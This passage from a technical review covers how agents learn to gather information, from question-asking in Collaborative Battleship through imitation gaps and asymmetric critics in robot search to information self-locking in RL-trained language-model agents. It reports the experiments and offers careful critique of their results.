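In the solo Battleship game in POBAX, the agent can gather information only by firing at squares. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Collaborative Battleship*, which adds questions. A player called the Captain searches an 8-by-8 board for four ships, each two to five squares long. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a question. A partner called the Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and only the shots affect the score.

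To see what makes a question good, suppose eight boards remain possible and are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. If the answer would be yes for four of them, either answer leaves four boards, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit. If the answer would be yes for only one board, there is a 1/8 chance that the answer identifies the board and a 7/8 chance that seven boards remain, which is 2.81 bits. The expected gain is then 3 − 7/8 × 2.81 = 0.54 bits.

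Spotters make mistakes, and mistakes lower these figures. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, and p is the probability that the true answer is yes, the expected gain is

h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The term before the minus sign is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will answer. The other term is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's mistakes and reveals nothing about the board. With ε = 0.1, the even split gains 0.53 bits, which is the most that any question can achieve, and the uneven one gains 0.25. A yes to the uneven question no longer settles the matter either. It raises the probability of the single board from 12.5% to only 56%.

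Grand and colleagues measured how accurately language models answered 931 questions from human games. Those accuracies can be turned into ceilings, if one assumes that mistakes are random and equally likely for either answer:

| Spotter | Accuracy | Gain from an even split (bits) | Gain from a one-to-seven split (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5, reasoning and writing code | 94% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
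| Assumed in the experiments | 90% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 68% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When GPT-4o reasoned and wrote a short program to work out each answer, its accuracy rose to 89%, and the ceiling rose from 0.09 to 0.49 bits. Human Spotters were right 92.5% of the time. Some questions were vague, such as whether the red ship was "close to" the green one, so their mistakes were not purely random.

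Even a player who asks perfect questions must resolve much of the uncertainty about the board by taking shots. There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, or 30 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Each question can remove at most 0.53 bits, so 15 questions can remove at most 8.

### Three strategies that are not learned

Grand and colleagues combined language models with a program that keeps a weighted sample of possible boards. The program translates each question into Python code, runs it on every board in the sample and adds up the weights of those that give a yes. It uses this approximate belief in three ways:

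- To choose a question, the language model proposes up to ten candidates, and the program picks the one with the greatest expected information gain.
- To choose a shot, the program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- To decide between them, it estimates how likely its best shot would be to hit after hearing the answer. It multiplies this probability by 0.95 and asks only if the result exceeds the chance of a hit now.

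For example, the program asks a question if doing so would raise the chance of a hit from 50% to 60%, but shoots if a question would raise it only from 90% to 93%. This rule estimates the value of the information one step ahead, while the program chooses which question to ask by information gain alone.

All three strategies work at run time without changing the language model, and no agent learns them by RL. The results therefore show how much play can improve with better search, but not whether training would produce that search.

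Each Captain played 54 games, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A perfect score is 1.

| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Questions with no gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with human Spotters | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Program that picks the likeliest square and never asks | None | None | 0.614 |
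| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, chosen questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout, chosen shots | 0.266 | 14.6% | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, all three strategies | 0.490 | 0% | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, all three strategies | 0.513 | 0% | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, chosen questions | 0.499 | 0% | 0.698 |

Grand and colleagues report that choosing among candidate questions raised the expected gain by up to 0.227 bits per question and brought it to as much as 94.2% of the ceiling. These two figures are for different models. Llama-4-Scout improved by 0.227 bits, reaching 88% of the ceiling. GPT-5 reached about 94%, starting from 0.470 bits, which was already well above the human average.

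Better questions nearly doubled Llama-4-Scout's information gain but raised its targeting score by only 0.026, because the model still chose its own shots and made poor use of the answers. Letting the program choose the shots raised the score by 0.318. Without that help, Llama-4-Scout asked about 15 questions per game and did far worse than the program that asked none.

The effect of the questions is easier to see when the program chooses every shot. The program scored 0.614 without questions, 0.685 with Llama-4-Scout's own questions and 0.741 with the best of its candidates. Deciding when to ask added 0.023. With all three strategies, Llama-4-Scout needed fewer shots than human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards, up from 8%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

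GPT-5 might have done better by asking more questions. It asked about eight per game, the same as humans, and finished in 23 shots on average. The two weaker models with all three strategies used nearly all 15 of their questions and finished in 20 to 21 shots. Grand and colleagues interpret the stronger players' fewer questions as a sign that they used their information well, but players gain nothing in this game by leaving questions unused.

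The approach also worked in *Guess Who?*, where the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. If the answers were always right, seven questions that each halved the remaining characters would be enough, because 2⁷ is 128. When a program chose both the questions and the final guess, Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. In both games, the researchers could easily give the program possible boards or characters to test. For problems where the possibilities are harder to supply, they suggest learning a model that generates them.

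## Robots trained with access to the hidden state

A robot looking for a cup in a kitchen cannot list every place the cup might be, so it cannot compute its belief as the odour and Battleship programs did. During training, however, its designers can often look up the hidden state, either in a simulator or with extra sensors in the laboratory. They can train an agent that knows the state and have the robot copy it, but this fails when the task requires a search.

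### Two doors and a sign

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives a reward of -10. A sign shows where the prize is, but walking to the sign and back reduces the total reward by 2.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known-state agent | Opens the prize door at once | 10 |
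| Copy without the state | Opens a door at random | 0 |
| Searcher | Reads the sign, then opens the prize door | 8 |

The known-state agent never visits the sign, because the trip would only reduce its reward. It opens the left door in half of its episodes and the right door in the other half, and the copy can't observe anything that distinguishes the two cases. The copy therefore learns to open each door half the time.

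If some training episodes began in front of the sign, the copy would learn to open whichever door the sign indicated. But it still wouldn't walk to the sign in an ordinary episode, because the agent it copies never does. Further training by trial and error may not help either, because a policy that never walks to the sign can't learn whether doing so increases its reward.

### Planning as if the state will soon be known

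Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a planning shortcut with a related flaw, called QMDP. The planner first solves the easier problem in which the agent always sees the state. This gives Q(s, a), the total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly with full knowledge. When the state is hidden, the planner averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

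Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This formula assumes that the agent will see the whole state from the next step onward. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that any reduction in uncertainty is therefore incidental.

At the two doors, QMDP assigns a value of 0 to opening either door and −2 + 10 = 8 to the trip to the sign. The agent correctly chooses the trip, but any other walk of the same length would also be worth 8, so the value doesn't depend on the sign. If the agent may stand still without a penalty, QMDP assigns that a value of 10. The agent then stands still forever, because QMDP always assumes the state will be known at the next step.

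The Tiger problem hides this flaw because listening is the only alternative to opening a door. QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9, so in the one-door version the agent listens until one side leads by three growls and opening is worth 9.4, which is a good rule. Planners of this kind can thus gather information by accident when no other way to wait has a smaller penalty, even though, as *Hindsight is Only 50/50* objects, they have "no motivation to gain information".

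QMDP is quick to compute, and *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes its values as an upper bound on the reward an agent can get without seeing the state.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied the same problem in agents that learn from a teacher. The imitation gap is the difference between the policy of a well-informed teacher and the policy that a less-informed student learns by imitating it. They prove that a student that imitates as well as its observations allow will learn the teacher's average behaviour:

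π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

The average is over all states s consistent with the student's observation o. If the teacher never takes a particular action in any of those states, the student never takes it either, however useful it would be.

One example has four doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code and always hides a reward of 1. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and their order changes in every episode. The teacher knows the order and always opens the door with the reward of 2. Its student can't see the order, so it opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −0.67, although it could earn 1 every time by learning the code. Following imitation with RL is worse here than using RL alone, because the student has to unlearn its habit of opening the unlocked doors before it can find the code by chance.

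In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student can see only a short distance. If each end is 10 squares away and the student sees one square ahead, a sensible searcher walks in one direction and sees an end after nine steps. A student whose teacher knows the goal's location steps left or right at random and needs 81 steps on average.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher only where imitation can work. It trains an extra network purely to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. Where this network predicts well, the student mostly imitates. Where it predicts badly, the student mostly learns from reward:

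loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × RL loss

The weight w is close to 1 when the prediction matches the teacher and close to 0 when it does not. In the two-door example, w would be low at the start, when the best prediction is an even split, and high once the agent has read the sign. The agent would still have to discover the trip to the sign through RL, but the teacher would show it how to use what it read. This would ease the difficulty described earlier in the Tiger problem, where listening has no benefit until the agent can act on what it hears. Across 13 tasks, Weihs and colleagues found that ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, RL alone and simpler combinations of the two.

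### Giving the state only to the critic

Other methods need no teacher. Many RL programs train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The training program uses the critic's estimates to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The robot needs only the actor after training, so the critic can receive information that the robot will never have. Pinto and colleagues introduced this asymmetric actor-critic method for camera-guided robots in 2018. The policy chooses actions based on its own observations throughout training, so it can discover a search that no agent that knew the hidden state would perform.

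However, Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that a critic that receives only the state can discourage searching. Suppose the agent reads the sign and returns to its starting point between the doors. The prize and the agent are exactly where they were before, so the state is the same and the critic's estimate V is too. A common way to judge an action is to add its immediate reward to the critic's estimate for the next state, then subtract the estimate for the current one. For the trip to the sign, this gives

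−2 + V − V = −2

The agent has learned where the prize is, but training treats the trip as a pure loss and makes the agent less likely to repeat it. If training instead used the actual reward of 10 at the end of the episode, it would credit the trip with that reward, but its value estimates would be noisier.

Baisero and Amato prove that a state-only value is generally not well defined. The value of standing between the doors depends on whether the agent has read the sign, and the state does not include this. Even when the value is well defined, it is generally biased. The problem disappears if every observation reveals the whole state and the policy needs only the latest one. Baisero and Amato note that Pinto and colleagues' tests were close to this case, since the camera had an almost complete view of the workspace.

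Their correction is to give the critic both the state s and the history h of the agent's actions and observations. Averaged over the agent's belief, the resulting values equal the correct value of the history:

V(h) = E[ V(h, s) | h ]

For an agent that has so far guessed and seldom visited the sign, V is about 0 before the trip and 10 after it if the agent uses what it read. The trip now scores −2 + 10 − 0 = 8.

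They compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each. Two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, closely resemble the two doors because the agent must visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only the critic with both state and history led to a policy that solved them. At the fork, its estimates were higher if the agent had already visited the priest, while the state-only critic's estimates were the same whether or not it had. The state-only critic was competitive on just one task. The history-only critic failed on three, including both Heaven-Hell tasks, apparently because it had trouble learning a useful summary of the history.

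It is less clear why the state helps a critic that already has the history. Baisero and Amato argue that the state adds no information that the policy's training requires. They suggest that it serves as a hint about the agent's belief, so the critic has less to work out. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) prove that, for agents with a fixed form of memory, a critic with access to the state is less affected when the memory fails to distinguish different situations. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that there is still no detailed explanation of the benefit for agents that use the hidden state to learn a model of the world.

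### When the correction matters

The corrected critic does not always lead to a better policy. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports similar results for all types of critic in most of its environments. The critic with both inputs usually did better on tasks that were complicated or let agents observe less, such as one in which agents had to work out where their teammates were. In theory, its estimates are the noisiest.

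It also needs a second recurrent network to summarise the history. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the critic can use the policy's memory instead. The policy's future choices depend on the past only through that memory, and the environment's future depends only on the state and those choices, so the memory and the state together predict future reward as well as the full history and the state do.

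They tested this on a simulated drone that had 10 seconds to get within 20 cm of another drone, using only its camera. In an open arena, the state-only critic did about as well as the new one. In an arena with a wall that could hide the target, the new critic did slightly better. This small difference is weak evidence about search, because the reward included a bonus for keeping the target in view, which directly rewards looking even if the critic's estimates don't capture the later benefit of looking. In both arenas, the new critic also learned faster than a critic with its own recurrent network.

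Another critic, given the state, the latest observation and the previous action, learned nothing useful in either arena. Louette and colleagues say this confirms that the critic needs memory, but the state-only critic had no memory either and learned well. The failure more likely came from some difficulty in training that particular network.

### AAWR: learning to search on real robots

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, applied asymmetric training to real robots, which can't practise for millions of steps. Their method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), starts from recorded demonstrations. It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The policy maximises

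E[ exp(A(s, z, a)/β) × log π(a | z) ]

Here z is the information available to the robot, including any memory, and s is the hidden state or the output of extra sensors. The advantage A is the critic's estimate of how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. A smaller β makes the policy concentrate more on the best actions. After learning from the demonstrations, the robot can practise and add its own experience to the data. In both stages, only the critics receive s.

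The two-door example shows a weakness in this objective. Suppose the recorded first moves are split equally between the left door, the right door and the sign, and β is 2. Leaving out a factor common to all three, the sign gets a weight of exp(8/2), or about 55. A door gets exp(10/2), or about 148, when it hides the prize and almost 0 when it does not, for an average of 74. The policy would then visit the sign only 27% of the time, because the exponential gives too much weight to lucky guesses. Averaging the advantage over the two possible states before taking the exponential would give each door a weight of 1, and the policy would visit the sign 96% of the time.

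Hu and colleagues present their objective as equivalent to the best limited improvement of a policy that cannot see the state, but this example shows that the two can differ. In their proof, they first find an improved policy that sees the state and then fit the robot's policy to it, which reintroduces part of the imitation gap. A larger β reduces the problem, and at a β of 5 the sign gets more weight than either door.

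They tested AAWR on three simulated and five real tasks:

| Task | What the policy receives | Extra information for the critics | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage Pick (simulated) | Side-camera view of a tiny marble | Marble's position | 100 |
| Fully Observed Pick (simulated) | Side-camera view of a block | Block's position | 100 |
| Active Perception Koch (simulated) | Narrow wrist-camera view | Cube's position | 100 |
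| Blind Pick (real) | Joint positions and a sweet's starting position | Sweet's current position | About 100 |
| Bookshelf-P and Bookshelf-D (real) | Wrist camera and past gripper positions | Target's outline in the image | 152 and 109 |
| Shelf-Cabinet (real) | Same as Bookshelf | Same as Bookshelf | 35 |
| Complex (real) | Same as Bookshelf | Same as Bookshelf | 50 |

The main baselines were AWR, which is the same method without the extra information, and behaviour cloning, which imitates the successful demonstrations. AAWR did better than both on Camouflage Pick and Fully Observed Pick. Nothing important is hidden in Fully Observed Pick, so AAWR's advantage there cannot come from better searching. Hu and colleagues suggest that the critic doesn't need to learn to find the block in the image because it is given the block's position.

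Active Perception Koch is the clearest test of copying a known-state agent. The camera's view is so narrow that the robot must look for the cube before picking it up. A teacher given the cube's position succeeded almost every time. The student trained to copy it learned to head for the centre of the workspace and levelled off at 80%, failing when the cube was in a corner outside the camera's view. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached about 100%. It learned this during 900,000 steps of practice, since the demonstrations came from a script that was given the cube's position and so could not have taught scanning. Another baseline let the policy use the hidden state during training at a penalty, and its performance collapsed once that information was removed.

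In Blind Pick, a real robot arm had to grasp a small sweet by sensing through its joints whether the gripper had closed on it. After 1,200 steps of practice, AAWR picked up the sweet in 89% of trials and AWR in 55%. Behaviour cloning, which involved no practice, succeeded in 41%.

### Finding an object and handing over

In the last four tasks, AAWR searched for a toy and π0 then tried to grasp it. π0 is a general manipulation model that follows plain-language instructions but has no memory of earlier images. An object detector checked the wrist camera every five steps, and π0 took over when the detector found the toy in two checks in a row. AAWR learned these tasks from demonstrations alone. Its policy received a map of where the camera had already pointed, so it did not have to learn to remember this.

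The search score gives equal weight to getting the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view. The completion rate is the percentage of trials in which π0 then grasped the toy. Each cell below lists the search score, completion rate and average number of steps needed to find and approach the toy.

| Method | Bookshelf-P | Bookshelf-D | Shelf-Cabinet | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 92 / 44 / 37 | 81 / 44 / 27 | 78 / 40 / 46 | 73 / 50 / 43 |
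| AWR | 80 / 0 / 34 | 63 / 17 / 30 | 52 / 10 / 38 | 33 / 40 / 67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30 / 20 / 84 | 48 / 17 / 23 | 28 / 15 / 125 | 32 / 15 / 77 |
| π0 alone | 11 / 17 / 263 | 67 / 33 / 230 | 10 / 10 / 280 | 30 / 20 / 253 |
| π0 directed by Gemini 2.5 | 31 / 28 / 322 | 33 / 17 / 282 | 28 / 15 / 382 | 15 / 10 / 375 |
| Programmed exhaustive search | 64 / 44 / 105 | 96 / 22 / 107 | 53 / 45 / 183 | 78 / 30 / 297 |

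AAWR's completion rate averages 45% across the four tasks, compared with 17% for AWR, so giving the critics extra information helped. AWR often spotted the toy but then drifted away, or handed control to π0 when π0 had a poor view of the toy.

AAWR's advantage over exhaustive search, which visits every hiding place in a fixed order, is less clear. Exhaustive search averaged 35%, about 9 points below AAWR, but that difference is roughly as large as its standard error. Exhaustive search also had the higher search score in two tasks. AAWR's clearest advantage was speed, as it took between a seventh and about a third as many steps as exhaustive search.

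Finding the toy did not guarantee success. When people steered the camera to collect the demonstrations, π0 then succeeded about 50% of the time in the bookshelf tasks, 74% in Shelf-Cabinet and 94% in Complex. These figures are only rough ceilings for AAWR, because Hu and colleagues discarded some faulty recordings. AAWR came close to them in the bookshelf tasks but fell well short in the other two.

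The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. The results for Complex in the table come from 50 demonstrations by one expert. With 195 demonstrations by four people of varying skill, AAWR's search score fell to 55 and its completion rate to 20%, below the 30% for exhaustive search. All policies trained on these demonstrations had trouble moving to the left side of the scene, even though some of the demonstrations included that movement.

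Hu and colleagues moved the toy and the distracting objects between trials but kept the furniture in place. The policy could therefore have learned where to look in this room, and the tests cannot show whether it would search a different one sensibly.

### ActiveArena: workspaces too wide for one view

*ActiveArena* covers a broader range of tasks, each of which requires a search. Li and colleagues started from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator in which a fixed camera can see everything on a small tabletop. They replaced the tabletop with a 180-degree half-ring around the robot, and in some tasks added a second level 35 cm higher. The camera covers only about 75 degrees horizontally.

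In every task, the first view is not enough to choose the correct action, but the robot can obtain the missing information by looking around or handling objects. This information remains relevant after it leaves the camera's view and must influence what the robot does next. In one task, the robot picks up a can, turns it to read the production date on the back, and places it in either the area for valid cans or the area for expired ones.

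The policies imitate 100 demonstrations per task. The program controlling the demonstrator includes a routine that turns it from sector to sector until an object comes into view, even though the simulator stores every object's location. This avoids the imitation gap because the policies can learn to search by copying the demonstrator.

Li and colleagues tested six existing robot policies and 13 versions of their own. The table shows the existing policies and three of the new versions. The last two columns break down failures only for scenes with new backgrounds, new lighting and denser clutter.

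| Policy | Success, familiar scenes | Success, changed scenes | Failures: never saw all relevant objects | Failures: saw them all, but not in the final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 35.6% | 2.1% | 20.6% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 25.2% | 43.8% |
| SaPaVe | 20.9% | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.6% |
| HiF-VLA | 10.7% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| MemoryVLA | 22.2% | 11.2% | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| MemER | 35.3% | 23.4% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
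| ActiveArena-OFT | 63.0% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| ActiveArena-Plan | 61.0% | 45.5% | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| ActiveArena-Fixed | 0.3% | 0.2% | 97.3% | 0% |

The first three policies have no memory of earlier images. In one task, π0.5 kept returning to a block it had already placed. In another, it repeatedly inspected an object's hidden colour without using the result. MemER, which stores selected images, moved on to the next step in both tasks.

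ActiveArena-OFT, the best policy, stores an image every 16 steps. Without stored images, its success rate in changed scenes fell from 47.6% to 6.1%. The rate was 16.0% when the policy stored an image only when it judged that it had begun a new part of the task, because a mistimed judgment could leave out an important view. Removing the readings of the robot's own joints was almost as harmful as removing its memory, reducing success to 16.9%. It also made the robot's movements jerky, so a policy can score low on a search benchmark for reasons that have little to do with searching.

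The best policy found a single object and acted on it in 71% of trials in changed scenes, but succeeded in only 27% when it had to handle an object to reveal the information. Most of its failures occurred when it could already see everything relevant, so a good next test would be to give it the hidden facts at the start. If it still failed as often, the main problem would be handling the objects or deciding what to do with them.

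Li and colleagues also trained four of the policies on eight tasks with a real robot, such as finding a screwdriver among clutter and putting it in a basket. ActiveArena-OFT succeeded in 56% of trials, MemER in 34%, and SaPaVe and π0.5 in 24% each. ActiveArena-OFT succeeded in only 40% of trials on the XL T-shirt task, in which the robot had to compare the size labels on two similar shirts. In both the simulated and the real tests, the policies had been trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, so the results do not show whether they could perform a kind of search that had not been demonstrated.

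## Learning to ask and learning to use the answers

The ActiveArena policies learned to search by copying a demonstrator that already searched. An agent that learns from reward alone has to discover how to search. This is difficult because asking a good question earns no reward until the agent can use the answer, and the agent cannot learn to use answers until it receives some.

In the example with two doors and a sign, suppose that an agent that has read the sign opens the correct door with probability p. Its average reward is 10p − 10(1 − p) − 2 = 20p − 12, compared with 0 for opening a door at random. At first the agent cannot interpret the sign, so p is 0.5 and visiting the sign lowers its average reward by 2. The visit becomes worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.6. But the agent can improve p only in episodes when it visits the sign, and until p reaches 0.6, training makes those episodes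 rarer.

APPLE and the agents trained by Bachman and colleagues mostly avoided this trap because they also learned from the correct answers. Many other agents have to learn both skills from the task reward alone.

### DREAM: separate rewards for exploring and for solving

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a circular problem in this training, using the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot can explore for one episode in which its reward does not count, and must then cook well in later episodes. End-to-end methods train both stages on the reward for cooking. Until the robot can cook, finding the ingredients earns it no reward, so training discourages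 the search, but the robot cannot learn to cook without finding the ingredients.

An agent trained end to end can be slow to learn to gather information. In one small puzzle, one of several actions reveals which task the agent faces, and the others reveal nothing. The agent initially undervalues the revealing action because it has not yet learned what to do in each task, so it takes that action only when it acts at random. With eight actions and a random choice in 10% of episodes, this happens about once in 80 episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that learning to gather information separately from learning to use it can reduce the number of samples needed for such puzzles by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the exploration.

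Their method, DREAM, requires a label for each training task, such as the number of the kitchen. The label is useless in a new kitchen, but during training a network can memorise where the ingredients are in each numbered one. An encoder turns the label μ into a short, noisy code z, and a task policy learns to cook using z. Together they maximise

reward − λ I(z; μ)

where I(z; μ) is the amount of information the code contains about the label and λ sets the size of the penalty. Facts that do not help with cooking, such as the colour of the walls, add to the penalty without increasing the reward, so training tends to remove them from the code.

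A separate exploration policy learns to find the facts that remain. For each step, it receives the reward

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

where q is a network's estimate of the code from what the agent has seen, and c is a small penalty for taking another step. In a new kitchen, the agent explores, estimates the code with q and passes the estimate to the task policy.

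During training, the task policy is in effect a known-state agent, because the code supplies the facts it would otherwise have to find. Such an agent never searches, so copying it fails. DREAM instead uses it to identify which facts matter and trains another policy to find them. The exploration reward resembles the 2016 intrinsic reward but covers only information relevant to the task.

### Buses, kitchens and a sign

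Liu and colleagues tested this selectivity in a grid world where four coloured buses lead to the possible goals and four grey buses lead to places the agent never needs to visit. The destinations change from task to task. Each set has 4! = 24 possible arrangements, so learning the grey routes gives as much information as learning the coloured ones, about 4.6 bits. DREAM rode only the coloured buses and earned the best possible reward. Without the penalty on the code, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses. Two end-to-end methods did no better than an agent that never explored.

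DREAM also did nearly as well as possible in a simple cooking game with 64 possible kitchens. This was true both in the training kitchens and in the one kitchen held out of training, although a single kitchen is a very limited test of transfer.

In the hardest test, the agent saw a 3D scene through images of 80 by 60 pixels. It had to walk around a barrier, read a sign that said "blue", "red" or "green", and collect an object of that colour. The right object earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Choosing a colour at random would average −0.33, so an agent that cannot read the sign does better by collecting nothing. The end-to-end methods learned to do this and scored close to 0, and only DREAM learned to read the sign.

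This was a notable result in 2020, but the test had only three tasks, so it does not show whether DREAM could have used an unfamiliar sign. DREAM also assumes that exploration carries almost no penalty. Its exploration policy seeks any information the task policy uses, even if it adds little reward. In a task like the two doors, where looking and acting share one episode, the agent would also have to weigh the value of each fact against the penalty for finding it.

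*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also trained separate policies for exploring and solving, but rewarded the exploration policy for gaining any information about which task the agent was in. One network predicted what would happen next from the agent's history, and another predicted it from the task's identity. The reward was the first network's error minus the second's. In a region of pure noise, the network that knew the task had an average error of 1.312, but the average reward was −0.006 because knowing the task did not make the noise predictable. A reward for prediction error alone would have kept drawing the agent back to the noise.

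Even with this subtraction, the grey buses would still attract the agent, because their destinations depend on the task. This is why Liu and colleagues object to such exploration rewards. But MetaCURE adds some of the task reward to its exploration reward, which may reduce the problem.

### Information self-locking in language models

Language-model agents often receive a single outcome reward for a whole conversation. In the training game in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), for example, a small model must identify a secret word within 20 turns by asking yes-or-no questions. If it fails, it scores zero, no matter how many of its questions were good.

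Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found that this type of training can leave an agent asking uninformative questions and making poor use of the answers, even as its reward rises. They call this failure information self-locking. To study it, they split the agent's work into action selection (choosing what to ask) and belief tracking (updating its belief after each answer). They had the agents write down their beliefs as numbers after every reply so that they could measure the two skills separately.

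One of Zou and colleagues' tasks is preference estimation. The agent knows how a set of films scores on several attributes and must estimate how much weight a simulated user gives each one. Each turn, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. If one film scores higher on all of them, the user will prefer it whatever the weights are, so the answer reveals nothing. The researchers therefore count a question as informative only if each film is better on at least one of the chosen attributes.

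Belief tracking is measured by how much the cosine similarity between the agent's estimate and the true weights increases. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions. Suppose the true weights for action and humour are 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts with 0.5 for both, which gives a similarity of 0.78. If it changes its estimate to 0.7 and 0.3 after an answer, the similarity rises to 0.96, so the update scores +0.18. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its similarity has improved by more than 0.03 since the start, and 0 otherwise.

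In MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a simulated patient, questions the patient, and chooses one of four answers to a medical question. The measure of action selection is the number of new clinical facts a question elicits. The measure of belief tracking is the change in the agent's margin, which is its confidence in the right answer minus its confidence in the strongest wrong answer.

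On both tasks, plain RL raised the reward, but action selection stayed flat or got worse and belief tracking improved only slightly. To find out why, Zou and colleagues took fixed sequences of questions and answers and had the beliefs updated by either the agent or a stronger system, which was a set of hand-written rules or a more capable language model. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward when a stronger system interpreted the answers. The agent's poor updates had weakened the link between good questions and reward, so training did little to reinforce those questions. Llama-4-Scout had a similar weakness in Battleship, where better questions barely raised its score until a program used the answers to choose its shots.

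### Replacing every answer with "Unknown"

Zou and colleagues then replaced all the patient's replies in MediQ with "Unknown" and changed nothing else.

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Drop | Consistency of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 | 78.7 |
| After RL | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 | 92.8 |

RL raised the agent's reward but reduced its reliance on the patient's answers. It added 19.75 points when the patient replied normally and 25 points when the patient revealed nothing. The agent had apparently learned to get more out of the initial description, and the replies contributed about half as much to its score as before. Zou and colleagues interpret the higher consistency as stubbornness, meaning that the agent kept its initial judgement instead of revising it.

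Some of that consistency may be sensible. "Unknown" contains no evidence about the illness, so an agent that receives it should not change its belief. The untrained agent scored little more than the 25% expected from guessing, which may mean that the strange replies confused it. If RL taught the agent to ignore such replies, its score would drop less in this test even if it still used real answers just as well as before.

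The 5.25-point difference between the two drops could also be due to chance. The agents' MediQ scores are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 test cases. With that many cases, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less if the same cases appeared in every condition. The flat action-selection curves are therefore important supporting evidence.

These scores also do not match the main results, where the same model scores 39.00 before training and 50.50 after plain RL. The 2.25-point difference between the untrained scores could easily be chance. The 10.5-point difference between the trained scores is about three standard errors, so it more likely reflects a different training run, stopping point or algorithm. Zou and colleagues do not explain the larger difference or say which run they used for the intervention. The intervention is best read as a comparison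 within one unidentified run, and the size of the effect may not apply to the agent in the main results.

*Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) describes a related failure: during multi-turn RL, an agent's written reasoning can drift towards generic templates that depend little on its input. The text still varies, so ordinary measures of diversity can miss the problem.

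### A theorem about slow escape

Zou and colleagues also prove that an agent that starts out poor at both skills can improve only slowly. They define I as the amount by which the agent's questions would raise a perfect reasoner's confidence in the truth. C is the sum of all the increases in the agent's own confidence in the truth, ignoring any decreases. For one small training update of size η, they show that approximately

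increase in I ≤ η × α × C

increase in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. Question choice improves slowly when belief tracking is poor. Belief tracking can improve a little on its own, by making better use of the same evidence, but uninformative questions limit how far it can go.

The proof treats updates to the two skills separately, although one network performs both. It also makes several assumptions:

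- The hidden state stays fixed during an episode, and each question has one definite answer.
- The expected reward rises smoothly with the agent's final confidence in the truth.
- The agent's tendency to lose confidence in the truth does not depend on what it asks.
- No answer is expected to raise the agent's confidence by more than a constant times C.
- From any belief the agent can reach, its questions can supply at most a constant times I in further information.
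- Small differences in belief lead to only proportionately small differences later.

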